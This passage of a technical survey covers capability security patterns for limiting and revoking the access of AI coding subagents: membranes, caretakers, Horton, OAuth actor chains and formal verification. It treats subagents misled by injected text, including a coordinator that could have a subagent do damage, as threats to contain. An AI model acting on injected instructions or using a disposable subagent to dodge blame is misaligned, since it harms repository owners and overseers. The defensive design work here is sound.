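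JavaScript made membranes harder to write, because a program can do much more with an object than call its methods. It can read and set fields, list them, delete them, or look up the prototype the object inherits from. Van Cutsem and Miller's design for JavaScript proxies distinguishes 15 such operations, and a membrane has to control all of them. Van Cutsem and Miller avoid writing 15 separate checks by making each wrapper's handler a proxy too, so that every operation goes through a single function.

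One request bypassed this function. In their 2012 design, asking for a proxy's prototype returned the prototype of the object behind it without calling the handler, which would have given the reviewer an unwrapped reference. They fixed this by building each wrapper around a dummy object whose prototype is itself wrapped. The dummy creates another problem, because JavaScript lets an object declare a field permanently fixed, and a proxy can report such a field only if the object directly behind it has the field. The membrane must therefore copy each fixed field onto the dummy before reporting it. *Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) develops this rule further, and their design became the basis of proxies in the 2015 edition of the language standard, ECMAScript 6.

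Firefox uses membranes to separate websites from one another and from the browser's own code. According to Mozilla's *Script Security*, the browser keeps each page's objects in a separate compartment and puts a wrapper on every reference from one compartment to another. The browser chooses the type of wrapper based on the two compartments, so it doesn't have to identify the caller each time an object is used. Objects in the same compartment use each other directly, without extra overhead.

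In 2012 Mozilla added a form of revocation to this system to save memory. Add-ons often kept references to pages that the user had closed, which prevented Firefox from freeing those pages' memory. A patch by the engineer Kyle Huey, discussed in Mozilla's *Remove support for Chrome -> Content leaks*, cut the references. ("Chrome" means the browser's own privileged code.) When a page closes, Firefox searches the privileged compartments for wrappers that point into it, clears each wrapper's target, and makes any later use throw an error. It doesn't cut the references that ordinary web pages hold, because that would break websites.

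Mozilla's *Firefox 15 plugs the add-on leaks* (2012) reports the results. In one test with a leaky add-on installed, Firefox 15 used 4.8 times less memory than Firefox 14 after opening and closing 150 popular websites. Among users of test builds, the average number of "ghost windows", a sign of closed pages still in memory, fell from between three and four to below one. After some early fixes, losing references this way broke almost no code, which wasn't obvious beforehand because the software had been written without revocation in mind.

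Later bug reports describe the exceptions. Mozilla developers traced one leak to a reference that went through the browser's C++ code. The patch checked only for JavaScript wrappers and missed it, so even a mature membrane had left another route for access. The developers also found that the new errors interrupted add-ons' cleanup code, which sometimes caused new leaks. A coordinator that revokes a subagent's access in the middle of a task can expect to interrupt its cleanup in the same way.

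Because Firefox disables wrappers one at a time, a wrapper created after the sweep would work normally. Mozilla later changed the browser to return a dead wrapper for any request to wrap an object for a compartment it has already cut off. The sketch above doesn't need this rule because new wrappers check the same variable as the old ones. However, the sketch can use more memory than the sweep after revocation, because a wrapper keeps its original in memory for as long as anyone holds the wrapper. A fuller version would find the original through the tables and discard both tables when the coordinator revokes.

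Another Mozilla discussion shows that the choice of boundaries limits what anyone can revoke later. When engineers planned to merge the browser's privileged compartments into one, Mozilla's *Figure out what to do with wrapper nuking and same-compartment realms* noted that they would no longer be able to cut off a single sandbox. One proposal was to let a sandbox request its own compartment. Similarly, if five subagents share a membrane, the coordinator can only revoke all five at once.

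Salesforce reports that the overhead of its proxies is negligible with a few thousand of them and becomes observable in the tens of thousands. In its documentation's example, the slowdown is hardly noticeable for a list of 1,000 entries but very noticeable for one of 100,000. A subagent that opens a few branches and a few dozen files is far below these figures.

### Cap'n Web

References between separate machines need wrappers anyway, because a memory address on one machine means nothing on another. Cap'n Web, which Cloudflare released in September 2025, is an object-capability system for calling objects across a network. When a program sends a function or a suitably marked object, the recipient gets a stub, and calling the stub sends a message back to the original. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) explains that each end of a connection keeps one table of the objects it has exported and another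 of the references it has received. A client can't forge a stub for an object that the other side never sent. At launch Cloudflare called the system highly experimental, though it was already using it in one of its developer tools.

Kenton Varda, the creator of Cap'n Web, recommends it for agents. In a March 2026 talk, summarised in GitNation's *No REST for Cap'n Web* (2026), he proposes giving an agent only the stubs it needs instead of an access token, which it could leak. Cloudflare also lets one program on its servers start a sandbox and run arbitrary code in it. Varda writes in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (2025) that the capabilities given to the sandbox normally point back to the parent program, which supervises it and can pass requests on to outside resources. A harness needs the same position to put a caretaker or membrane in front of a subagent.

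Cap'n Web has no built-in operation for transitive revocation, in which a grantor withdraws a reference from everyone who has received it. The closest operation is disposal, which the holder controls. According to the *Cap'n Web* documentation, a holder disposes of a stub when it no longer needs it, and the target is released only when every duplicate has been disposed of. A subagent can therefore keep its access by not disposing of its stub.

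Closing a connection currently has a transitive effect. Suppose the coordinator serves the repository to the reviewer over one connection, and the reviewer passes a branch stub to the formatter over another, so that the formatter's calls travel through the reviewer. If the coordinator closes its connection to the reviewer, all stubs that came over it stop working, and the formatter's calls fail. However, the documentation says a future version may let the recipient connect directly to the object's owner. The formatter would then have its own connection to the repository, which might stay open after the reviewer's is closed. A developer who relies on this effect for security should check for that change before upgrading.

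Closing a connection also ends every grant made over it. To withdraw one grant and keep the rest, the coordinator has to export a revocable object. A membrane placed around the repository on the coordinator's side, before anything reaches the network, would also cover a branch returned through it. A plain caretaker wouldn't control that branch, because the branch would get its own stub. Cap'n Web copies plain records and lists, so the recipient would keep their contents after revocation with either a caretaker or a membrane.

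Short sessions are another option. Cap'n Web can send a batch of calls in a single web request, and all references obtained in the batch stop working when it ends. A subagent that gets its access this way has to request it again for the next batch, and the coordinator can refuse.

The similar call system in Cloudflare's server platform, Workers, also ties access to the life of a task. Cloudflare's *Lifecycle* states that if a caller disconnects, the platform cancels the called program's task at once, even if stubs remain, and that a caller counts as disconnected when its own task ends. If the coordinator, reviewer and formatter each ran as a Worker and each called the next, ending the coordinator's task should stop the other two in turn. A called program can postpone this by extending its own task past the normal end, which the platform lets any program do.

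## The Horton protocol and responsibility for delegated actions

A security officer can stop damage by revoking a caretaker without learning which agent caused it. This is an old criticism of capabilities, which work for whoever holds them. An object that receives a request therefore cannot log who sent it. Miller, Donnelley and Karp answered the criticism in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007). They trace it to a 1987 report by Gligor and colleagues and say that nobody had yet refuted it.

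"Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems: Horton's 'Who Done It?'" argues that a system needs both proactive controls, which prevent or limit harm, and reactive controls, which suspend the access of whoever caused it. A wiki, for example, can let strangers edit its pages but only read the page history. An administrator can then restore a vandalised page and block the vandal. Systems based on access lists are good at blocking, because every request carries a user's identity, but they are poor at limiting harm, because even a game of Solitaire runs with all its user's privileges. Capability systems are good at limiting harm but poor at blocking whoever caused it.

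The Horton protocol adds identities to a capability system without changing the objects that use it. When one party passes authority to another, Horton also records who is responsible for what the recipient does with that authority.

### Sealers and unsealers

Horton depends on an idea from Morris's *Protection in Programming Languages* (1973). His function `Createseal` returns a matching pair of functions, a sealer and an unsealer. The sealer puts an object in a box that reveals nothing about its contents, and only the matching unsealer can take the object out.

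Morris mostly kept both functions private to one module, so any box the module could open had to be one it had made. He also considered making the sealer public. Anyone can then seal something that only the holder of the unsealer can open, but the holder can't assume anything about the contents, because anyone could have sealed them.

Horton uses this public version to represent identities. Everyone may have Bob's sealer, and only Bob has his unsealer:

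```js
function makeIdentity(name) {
  const contents = new WeakMap();
  const who = {
    name,
    seal(value) {
      const box = {};
      contents.set(box, value);
      return box;
    }
  };
  const be = {
    unseal(box) {
      if (!contents.has(box)) throw new Error("not for " + name);
      return contents.get(box);
    }
  };
  return [who, be];
}

const [whoBob, beBob] = makeIdentity("Bob");
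```

The box is an empty object, and its contents are in a table that only these two functions can reach. Between machines, a public and a private encryption key can serve the same purpose. The name only makes logs readable. Anyone can call `makeIdentity("Carol")`, so Bob has to recognise Carol by the `who` object itself.

### Passing on access to Carol's object

Suppose Alice runs the coordinator, Bob runs an independent review service, and Carol hosts the repository. None of them trusts the others. The coordinator can already reach the reviewer and the repository, and it calls `reviewer.review(repo)`. In a plain capability system, this call would give the reviewer a reference to the repository.

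Under Horton, every link between two parties runs through a proxy on the caller's side and a stub on the other side. Each carries the identity of the party at the far end:

```
coordinator → Alice's proxy (for Bob)   → Bob's stub (for Alice)   → reviewer
coordinator → Alice's proxy (for Carol) → Carol's stub (for Alice) → repository
```

Alice's proxy logs each message as a request that Bob is responsible for serving, and Bob's stub logs it as a request that Alice is responsible for making. The call to `review` then proceeds as follows:

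1. Alice's proxy for Bob finds that the argument is her proxy for Carol. It takes from that proxy a reference to Carol's stub, along with Carol's public identity.
2. It asks Carol's stub to make another stub for Bob to use.
3. Carol's stub makes one for the same repository, labels it with Bob's identity, and can log the introduction.
4. Carol's stub wraps the new stub as a gift for Bob and returns the gift to Alice's proxy.
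5. Alice's proxy sends the `review` message to Bob's stub, with the gift and Carol's identity in place of the repository.
6. Bob's stub unwraps the gift and builds a proxy around the new stub, labelled with Carol's identity.
7. Bob's stub calls `review` on the reviewer, with this proxy as the argument.

This creates a third link, which bypasses Alice:

```
reviewer → Bob's proxy (for Carol) → Carol's stub (for Bob) → repository
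```

Carol now logs the reviewer's requests under Bob's name, and Bob logs the repository's behaviour under Carol's.

### Why the gift needs wrapping

The simplest design would send Bob's new stub through Alice's proxy unwrapped. Alice could then keep a copy and damage the repository through it, and Carol would blame Bob.

Sealing the stub with Bob's public sealer prevents this but allows the attack implied by Morris's warning. Alice could write a fake repository that returns faulty code, seal it for Bob, and present it as a gift from Carol. Bob would unseal it and blame Carol for the faults.

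Horton therefore seals a function in the box instead of the stub. Bob uses the function to get the stub from Carol:

```js
function wrap(stub, whoBob, beCarol) {       // runs on Carol's side
  const provide = fillBox => {
    const fill = beCarol.unseal(fillBox);
    fill(stub);
  };
  return whoBob.seal(provide);
}

function unwrap(gift, whoCarol, beBob) {     // runs on Bob's side
  const provide = beBob.unseal(gift);
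  let result = null;
  const fill = stub => { result = stub; };
  provide(whoCarol.seal(fill));
  return result;
}
```

Bob opens the gift and finds `provide`, which may not have come from Carol. He creates a function `fill` that stores a stub in his variable, seals `fill` in a box that only Carol can open, and passes the box to `provide`. Carol's real `provide` unseals `fill` and calls it with the stub. If Alice forged `provide`, she gets a box she can't open, and Bob's variable stays empty. Alice can't use Bob's stub either, because she can't open the gift.

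Alice can still ask Carol for a stub labelled "Alice", open that gift, and pass Bob's box to the real `provide` inside. Bob then gets a genuine stub of Carol's with Alice's name on it, so Alice takes the blame for whatever he does with it. Miller and colleagues regard her ability to take blame as a feature. They explain why Horton isn't simpler by presenting a series of cut-down versions, including two in which Alice can frame Bob or Carol.

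Horton protects each party's log from the other parties but not from its owner. Bob can still write false entries in his own log and mislead himself. Miller and colleagues accepted this because they didn't want the protocol to produce evidence that Bob could use against Carol in front of a third party.

### Cutting off Bob

Each stub acts as a caretaker that Carol controls. If she decides that Bob has abused the repository, she shuts off the stubs labelled with his identity. Alice's stub is a separate object, so the coordinator keeps working. Bob can likewise shut off his proxies for Carol if her repository turns out to be unreliable.

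With stacked caretakers, the reviewer's calls passed through a forwarder that the coordinator could switch off. In Horton's published code, Bob's stub points directly to the repository. A call therefore takes three messages no matter how many times access has been passed on, but Alice cannot switch off Bob's access. If Carol shuts off Alice's stub, Bob's keeps working. Carol could use her log of introductions to find every stub that descends from Alice's, but the published code does not do this.

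Horton also makes it harder to delegate only part of one's authority. If Alice puts a read-only filter in front of the repository and shares the filter with Bob, his requests reach Carol through Alice's proxy, and Carol blames Alice for them. Carol can log Bob by name only if she herself offers a read-only version that Alice can pass on. This limits Horton's use for subagents, since most of them should get less authority than their parents have.

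### When Alice created Bob

Miller and colleagues say that Carol should blame Bob separately from Alice, and cut off only him, only if she believes that he is not a pseudonym for Alice. An outside review company can meet this condition, perhaps by showing Carol a contract or a business registration, but a subagent that the coordinator has just spawned has no comparable evidence.

If the coordinator creates the reviewer's identity by calling `makeIdentity`, it also receives the reviewer's unsealer and can open any gift meant for the reviewer. The coordinator can then send requests through the reviewer's stub, just as Alice could when the stub travelled unwrapped. Carol's log lists the sender as "reviewer", but the request may have come from the coordinator. If she blocks the reviewer, the coordinator can spawn another reviewer under a new identity.

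The 2007 paper shows how parties who already have secure links can form new ones, but not how the first links come about. It therefore does not address a subagent's first link, which is the link to its parent that spawning creates.

A harness can solve part of the problem by creating the subagents' identities itself and keeping the unsealers away from the models. No agent can then pose as another, and Carol can rely on the name in her log as far as she trusts the harness. Some harnesses already record which agent created each subagent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that in the coding agent OpenHands, delegation goes through the same event stream as every other action and so becomes part of the agent's history.

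An accurate name doesn't make the reviewer independent, because the coordinator wrote its instructions and can replace it at will. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that in Codex's command-line tool, the model decides when to spawn a subagent and what task to give it. A coordinator influenced by an injected instruction could have a subagent do the damage and lose nothing when Carol blocks that subagent. Carol can use the name to decide whose access to suspend first, but she shouldn't treat it as evidence that the coordinator is innocent.

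### Who should answer for a subagent

After an incident, Carol must decide whose access to suspend and whom to hold responsible for the harm. Giving each subagent its own identity helps with suspension, even when the parent created the subagent. If the formatter is corrupting files because of text it read, Carol can stop it and let the coordinator finish its work.

Holding the formatter responsible achieves much less, because it has no money and may not exist by the time anyone complains. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, addresses this by grading each agent on its choice of delegates and the terms it set for them, as well as on its own performance. This gives a long-lived coordinator a reason to delegate carefully even if its subagents are disposable. For long delegation chains, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks",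 points at which an agent must accept liability for everything below it or stop.

These proposals still assign blame to an AI agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) avoids this with two records for each agent. The ownership record ties the agent to a responsible human, and the delegation record gives it certain permissions for a limited time. After the delegation expires or is revoked, the ownership record still shows who answers for what the agent did.

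*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places more responsibility on the machine. Under its "downstream principle", agents that make their own decisions are responsible for their choices, and a language model is responsible even for answering a prompt, since it doesn't have to answer. But the paper too gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, which is the part Carol can use, because she can bill an owner.

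The courts have had little chance to consider subagents, but a Canadian case about a chatbot suggests the same conclusion. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. The decision treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own digital infrastructure (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*). A company that blamed its coordinator's formatter would be making much the same argument as Air Canada. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) count agents created by other agents among those that need a responsible person. They describe it as an open legal question whether whoever is responsible for an orchestrating agent should be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for its whole swarm.

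By default, blame should pass from a subagent to its spawner, and on up to the person or company that deployed the first agent. Carol should depart from this rule only when she has evidence that someone else controls the subagent. The rule gives the owner a reason to narrow the grants, but it may do little to improve the agents' own behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents and the people around them often treated the owner as the responsible party, yet the agents did not reliably act as if accountable to that owner.

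### What Horton costs

Carol has to take part in every delegation, because Alice's proxy must ask her for a stub and Bob must contact her again to unwrap it. If she is offline, Alice can't share access in this way. The overhead is trivial when one harness runs all the proxies and stubs. If Carol is a remote code-hosting company, she has to support the protocol, and each introduction takes at least two round trips to her servers.

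Alice can also bypass the protocol, because nothing stops her proxy from giving Bob the stub that Carol made for Alice. Carol then blames Alice for everything Bob does, which is fair if Alice created Bob. But Carol can no longer tell the two apart or cut off one without the other.

No system can prevent this kind of sharing entirely. In *A thought on principals*, an online discussion, Shapiro (2025) suggested labelling the set of capabilities each user receives at login and using that label to identify the user in audit logs. A harness could label each subagent's first grant in the same way. Karp replied that users can share their login credentials, so an auditor "can only know who to hold responsible", not who acted. He added that people will share credentials if a system forbids them to delegate. Ben Laurie responded that auditors do not want to hear this. Karp answered that auditors just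 want someone to blame, and that anyone who shares credentials has volunteered to take the blame.

### Signed certificates

Miller and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that SPKI, a certificate system from the 1990s, let people delegate access to Carol's object without involving her. In the 2025 discussion, Karp called certificates a "more direct" way to assign responsibility than Horton and sketched how they would work.

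Suppose Alice owns the repository. She gives Bob a signed certificate that contains her label for him, and attaches her own root certificate to prove that she has the right to delegate. Bob issues a certificate to Dave in the same way. When Dave uses the repository, a verifier that Alice controls checks every link in the chain. If Dave does something bad, Alice holds Bob responsible and leaves him to deal with Dave. If Dave has a complaint about the repository, he takes it to Bob, who takes it to Alice. Each certificate is issued to a new public key, so the recipient can also use the key to identify whom to complain to.

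Miller answered that Horton works on top of any object-capability system, including one built from certificates. He asked for a case where certificates gave a different outcome that was not clearly worse. After Karp explained the scheme, Miller thought its logic was close to Horton's and possibly identical. Karp suspected the two schemes were equivalent, but neither man proved it.

They did identify one practical difference, which is that certificates carry evidence an auditor can check, while Horton leaves each party with its own log. Exposing a certificate also does little harm. Horton's logs are enough for an auditor who believes the parties, but proof that would hold up against a party's denial has to come from the underlying system.

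For spawned agents, Karp's rule has a clear advantage over Horton's because Alice doesn't have to work out whether Dave is independent of Bob. Bob is responsible for Dave's actions either way. If Bob is a reviewer that spawned Dave as a formatter, the blame for Dave's actions goes to Bob and then up the delegation chain.

How far the evidence can be trusted depends on who signs it. In some designs, the child alone signs the record that names its parent. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, point out that anyone who steals the child's key can name an innocent parent. They tested this design against one in which parent and child both sign, and the verifier accepted a parent forged with only the child's key in the first design but not in the second. Requiring both signatures added little delay. Over 30 tasks, in which one agent called another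 that used a tool and a small language model, the average time was 813 milliseconds with both signatures and 771 with no evidence. However, the parent has to be online to sign, and the delegation fails without its signature.

The second signature helps only if different people control the two keys. When one company runs both agents in Liu and Yu's system, it signs for both with a single key, and whoever holds that key can rewrite that part of the history. This is another case of the pseudonym problem. A signed record that the coordinator spawned the reviewer is only as trustworthy as the harness that signed it.

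### Actor chains in access tokens

Most online services rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account on another. An extension called token exchange lets a service trade the token it received for one that works at the next service. *RFC 8693*, the specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to do this. In impersonation, the new token makes the service indistinguishable from the user, while in delegation it names both the user and the party acting for the user. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, warns that using unmodified OAuth for agents leads either to impersonation, with the agent replaying the user's token, or to overly broad access keys.

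A delegation token names the party acting for the user in a field called `act`, and one `act` can contain another. If the coordinator, reviewer and formatter each exchanged tokens in turn, the formatter's token might include:

```json
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "formatter",
    "act": {
      "sub": "reviewer",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
    }
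  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the innermost is the earliest. Under the specification, a service deciding whether to allow a request must ignore all actors except the current one, because the earlier ones are "informational only". Carol could use the chain to investigate the formatter afterwards, but she couldn't refuse its requests on the grounds that a suspect reviewer had passed the access on. Revoking the reviewer's token also doesn't generally revoke the formatter's.

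The chain also depends on the server that issues the tokens. That server must validate both the user's token and the actor's token, but the specification does not require them to come from the same task. A dishonest intermediary with valid tokens from two tasks might therefore obtain a properly signed record of a delegation that never happened.

Several proposals from 2026 try to strengthen the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice between trusting the issuing server's account of the chain and having each actor sign its own step. An optional receipt lets a recipient confirm that it accepted responsibility for a particular request. *HDP* (2026) defines a token that starts with a human's authorisation and gains a signed entry for each agent. Liu and Yu note that HDP does not address stolen keys.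 In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable delegation chain. The same month, McGuinness (2026) observed in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications did not represent actors consistently across token types.

South and colleagues concentrate on the link between the human and the first agent. Their framework has three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check all three before it lets the agent in. They argue that this would reduce reliance on apparent authority, a legal doctrine that can bind a person to an agent's acts because the agent reasonably seemed to have permission.

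Their account of delegation between agents is looser. In their example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a request for financial data and a plain-English description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent turns the description into precise permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and sends them back for the user or the first agent to approve. The exchange leaves a clear record of what each agent agreed to. But if the accounting agent misreads the restriction and the first agent approves the permissions without noticing the mistake, the record will contain a properly authorised grant that the user never intended.

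## What model checking and proof establish about the patterns

So far, the case for caretakers and membranes has rested on reading their code. Reading works for ten lines of code running alone, but it easily misses mistakes that depend on the order in which several programs act. Researchers have looked for such mistakes with two formal methods, model checking and proof. A model checker explores every state that a small model of a system can reach and, if a property fails, prints a sequence of events that violates it. A proof can cover real code and systems of any size, but it takes far more work.

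### From languages to operating systems

Many of the patterns were designed for programming languages in which only one piece of code runs at a time, but in an operating system such as seL4, processes run concurrently. In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray asked which patterns still work under concurrency. He modelled them in CSP, a notation for processes that interact by exchanging messages, and tested the models with the FDR model checker. For each property, he wrote a specification that allows all behaviour except violations of the property. FDR then checked that the specification allowed every sequence of events the system could perform.

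An untrusted object in this model may send a message along any capability it holds and pass any capability it holds as the argument. When it receives a message, it gains the capability in the message and a capability to the sender. In the operating-system version, it can act at any time and never has to wait for a reply. In the language version, only one object is active at a time, and that object becomes inactive when it sends a message. A property that holds against these objects holds whatever they do, because neither version assumes a particular attack. This suits subagents, because nobody can list in advance what a language model might do after reading hostile text.

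Murray surrounded a membrane with three such objects. In the earlier example, these are the reviewer on the outside, and the repository and one of its branches on the inside. In both settings, FDR found no sequence in which the reviewer calls the repository or the branch directly. This confirms the informal argument that no direct reference can cross a membrane, even if the repository helps the reviewer.

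Murray required that a revocable membrane make no further calls to any of the three objects once the revoker has returned. This property held in the language setting but not in the operating system, where the membrane can check the switch just before a revocation and forward the call just after it.

The sealer failed more seriously. Murray tested an implementation by Marc Stiegler in which the sealer and unsealer share a slot that stores one capability. Calling a box copies its contents into the slot. The unsealer empties the slot, calls the box it was given, and returns whatever the slot then contains. Suppose Alice has the unsealer but no box, and Bob has a box but no unsealer. Alice passes the unsealer a worthless object in place of a box. If Bob calls his box after the unsealer has emptied the slot, the unsealer returns the contents of Bob's box to Alice. The `makeIdentity` function shown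 earlier looks up each box in a table instead of using a shared slot, so this attack doesn't work on it.

| Pattern | Property | One thread | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | No direct reference crosses | Holds | Holds |
| Revocable membrane | No call goes through after revocation | Holds | Fails |
| Sealer with a shared slot | Nobody gets the contents without the box | Holds | Fails |

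FDR at first reported a failure for the single-threaded sealer as well. In the failing sequence, an object returned its answer to the wrong caller, which real languages such as Joe-E don't allow. The property held once Murray excluded this behaviour.

### Systems of any size

These models contained only a handful of objects. In his doctoral thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), Murray extended the membrane results to systems of any size. He merged all the objects on each side of the membrane into a single object that can do anything any of them could. He then applied a theorem about processes that treat object identities as interchangeable. For this system, the theorem implies that checking with one or two identities of each type covers every larger number.

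The result therefore holds however the reviewer, the formatter and any further subagents outside the coordinator's membrane pass access among themselves. It also holds if they make membranes for one another, because an untrusted object can behave like a forwarder.

The thesis also shows that, in the concurrent setting, the race lets each wrapper forward at most one more call after the switch closes. For stacked caretakers, that would mean one late call in total, because all the agents below the coordinator's caretaker have to go through that one object. A membrane has many wrappers, and each could let one late call through. The limit also depends on each wrapper finishing one call before it accepts the next, as Murray's wrappers do, since a wrapper that handles twenty calls at once could let all twenty through.

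### The failing sequence and its repair

Stefan and Mitchell repeated the work with another model checker, Murphi, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (2011) and got the same results for all three patterns. They checked that a caretaker forwards no message after revocation. To define "after", their model has a clock that advances with each message and a record of when the switch last changed. They modelled concurrency as a network that can hold between two and four messages at once.

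Their caretaker consists of a forwarder, a switch and a revoker, which are separate objects that communicate by messages. With the names from the earlier example, this sequence breaks the property:

1. The reviewer sends a call to the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks the switch whether access is on.
3. The switch returns "true".
4. The coordinator calls the revoker, which turns the switch off.
5. The revoker returns, so the coordinator believes that access has ended.
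6. The forwarder, relying on the answer from step 3, sends the reviewer's call to the repository.

After step 5 the coordinator may start work that is safe only if nobody else can write to the repository.

The earlier `makeCaretaker` function doesn't have this problem inside a single JavaScript program, because no other code can run between the moment it reads `target` and the moment the call begins. A small change introduces the problem:

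```js
async send(method, ...args) {
  if (!await grants.isActive(grantId)) throw new Error("revoked");
  return target[method](...args);
}
```

This caretaker queries a separate service to check whether the grant is still active. The coordinator can revoke the grant after the service has looked it up but before the caretaker acts on the result. A harness that keeps its grants in a database could easily contain code like this.

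Stefan and Mitchell repaired the caretaker by moving the switch to a gate in front of the repository. The reviewer's forwarder no longer checks anything and only packs up each message and sends it to the gate. The gate keeps the switch in its own variable and checks it immediately before making the call. Murphi explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired design without finding a violation. Stefan and Mitchell also reproduced the original attack in real code, using three processes and the distributed part of the E language, and wrote the repaired caretaker in E. They repaired the sealer by having each box put a reference to itself in the slot along with its contents, so that the unsealer can compare that reference with the box it was asked to open.

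The repaired caretaker is still open to another attack, which Murray did not find. Revocation requires a message, and a reviewer that floods the network can delay that message while its own calls keep going through. Stefan and Mitchell suggest merging the grantor with the gate, so that turning off the switch doesn't require a message. A harness that keeps the switches in its own memory also avoids the message when the harness itself decides to revoke.

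### When the change happens

Murphi checked a property about when a message leaves the gate. If the repository is on another machine, a call that left just before the revocation can still change a file afterwards. To prevent this, the repository has to check the grant in the same indivisible step as the write.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves in the Lean proof assistant that services built this way make no unauthorised change. The proof assumes that every protected change goes through such a service and that whoever issues the approvals is honest.

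Santos-Grueiro also shows how a service can check current evidence and still get the wrong answer. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second approval, for version 8, is given and then withdrawn. The first approval is still active. If the service checks separately for an active approval and for an approval that names the current version, both checks pass, although no active approval covers version 8. The service must therefore require the same approval to pass both checks. A harness that combines records from several agents could make the same mistake.

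### Robust safety

A model checker examines a simplified description of a pattern. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) instead verified working code for a sealer, a caretaker and a membrane. They wrote the code in a small programming language with functions, shared memory and threads, and checked their proofs with the Coq proof assistant.

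Their main theorem concerns a property called robust safety. Trusted code may contain assertions, which are statements its programmer expects to be true whenever the program reaches them. If the programmer proves that the trusted code gives out only "low-integrity" values, the theorem guarantees that none of its assertions will fail, whatever untrusted code runs alongside it. The untrusted code can contain type errors, crash or run forever, but it can't contain assertions of its own, which it could make fail on purpose, and it can't start out with the addresses of private memory.

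A low-integrity value is one from which no program can extract a direct reference to private memory. Numbers always qualify. A pair qualifies if both halves do, and a function qualifies if it returns only low-integrity results when given low-integrity arguments.

This definition would expose the `useBranch` leak described earlier. Before wrapping a function in the verified caretaker, a programmer must prove that the function returns only low-integrity values. `useBranch` returns the repository itself, which the coordinator wants to keep private, so the proof would fail and the programmer would learn of the leak before anyone could exploit it.

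Swasey and colleagues avoid the race with a lock. Every call through their caretaker takes the lock, checks the switch, runs the function and releases the lock. Turning the caretaker off requires the same lock, so it can't happen between the check and the call. They demonstrate this with a memory cell that must contain an even number whenever untrusted code can reach it. The trusted code turns the caretaker off, writes 1, writes 0 and turns the caretaker on again. They prove that the untrusted code never reads the 1.

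The lock would be awkward for agents, because revocation has to wait for any call in progress. If the reviewer has started a ten-minute test run through the caretaker, the coordinator may wait ten minutes for its revocation to take effect. If the test run hangs, which the proof doesn't rule out, the coordinator waits forever. The lock also forces calls through the same caretaker to run one at a time. A coordinator needs a safe way to abort calls if it must revoke immediately and also know that nothing is still running.

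To use the membrane, the programmer supplies one function that replaces private memory locations with safe stand-ins and another that does the reverse. Swasey and colleagues prove that the membrane then correctly translates every kind of value in the language, including functions that take other functions as arguments. The informal argument for membranes relied on this kind of recursive wrapping.

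The verified membrane has no revoker, however, and its specification doesn't guarantee that the same object always gets the same wrapper. The language also lacks the JavaScript features that make browser membranes hard to write. In 2017 Swasey and colleagues were still working on an extension that could handle Firefox's membrane.

Robust safety protects private state from corruption, but it doesn't keep data secret. Plain data always counts as low-integrity, so a verified program may still pass a password to untrusted code.

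### Tracking capabilities in types

The approaches so far enforce their limits while the program runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, enforce many of them beforehand. In their system, TACIT, an agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value might retain, and rejects any program that breaks the rules. For example, an agent can use files only inside a block that requests access to them:

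```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("layout.py").read()
}
```

This block tries to return a function that would read the file after access has ended. The compiler rejects it because the function's type mentions `fs`, which has no meaning outside the block. A plain caretaker would let a file handle obtained from `fs` escape, but here the handle can't leave the block either, because its type also mentions `fs`.

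The type checker makes revocation unnecessary when a grant ends at a point known in advance, such as the end of a block, but it can't end a grant early. The compiler checks the reviewer's program before it runs, so it can't act on a malicious comment that the reviewer reads twenty minutes later. The coordinator still needs a run-time switch to cut off access at that moment. TACIT already does some checks at run time, such as whether a file is inside the permitted directory. Its guarantees don't cover outside commands that the agent starts, which might keep running after the block has ended.

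Types can still reduce how much a coordinator has to revoke. In TACIT, file access granted in one turn of a conversation is invalid in the next, so the agent has to request it again and a harness could refuse. Each file handle also records the file system it came from, so a library author could add early revocation by making every handle check a switch in that file system before each operation.

Odersky and colleagues say an agent could give a subagent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject any subagent code that exceeded them. They leave a full test with several agents to future work. Their safety experiments tested secrecy instead, in 131 trials with each of two models. When the types marked secret files as classified, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without the marking, secrets appeared in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 11 with MiniMax M2.5.

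The extra checking adds little overhead. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that tracking capabilities took less than 15% of the time to compile Scala's standard library. In TACIT, agents had to correct and resubmit at most 8% of their programs on a customer-service benchmark, and they completed about as many tasks as agents with ordinary tools.

Machine-checked proofs cover the core of the type system. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a way to exclude whole kinds of capability, with a proof of type safety in Lean. But TACIT relies on a restricted form of Scala called safe mode, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no proof that safe mode provides the guarantees it promises.

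### What the results assume

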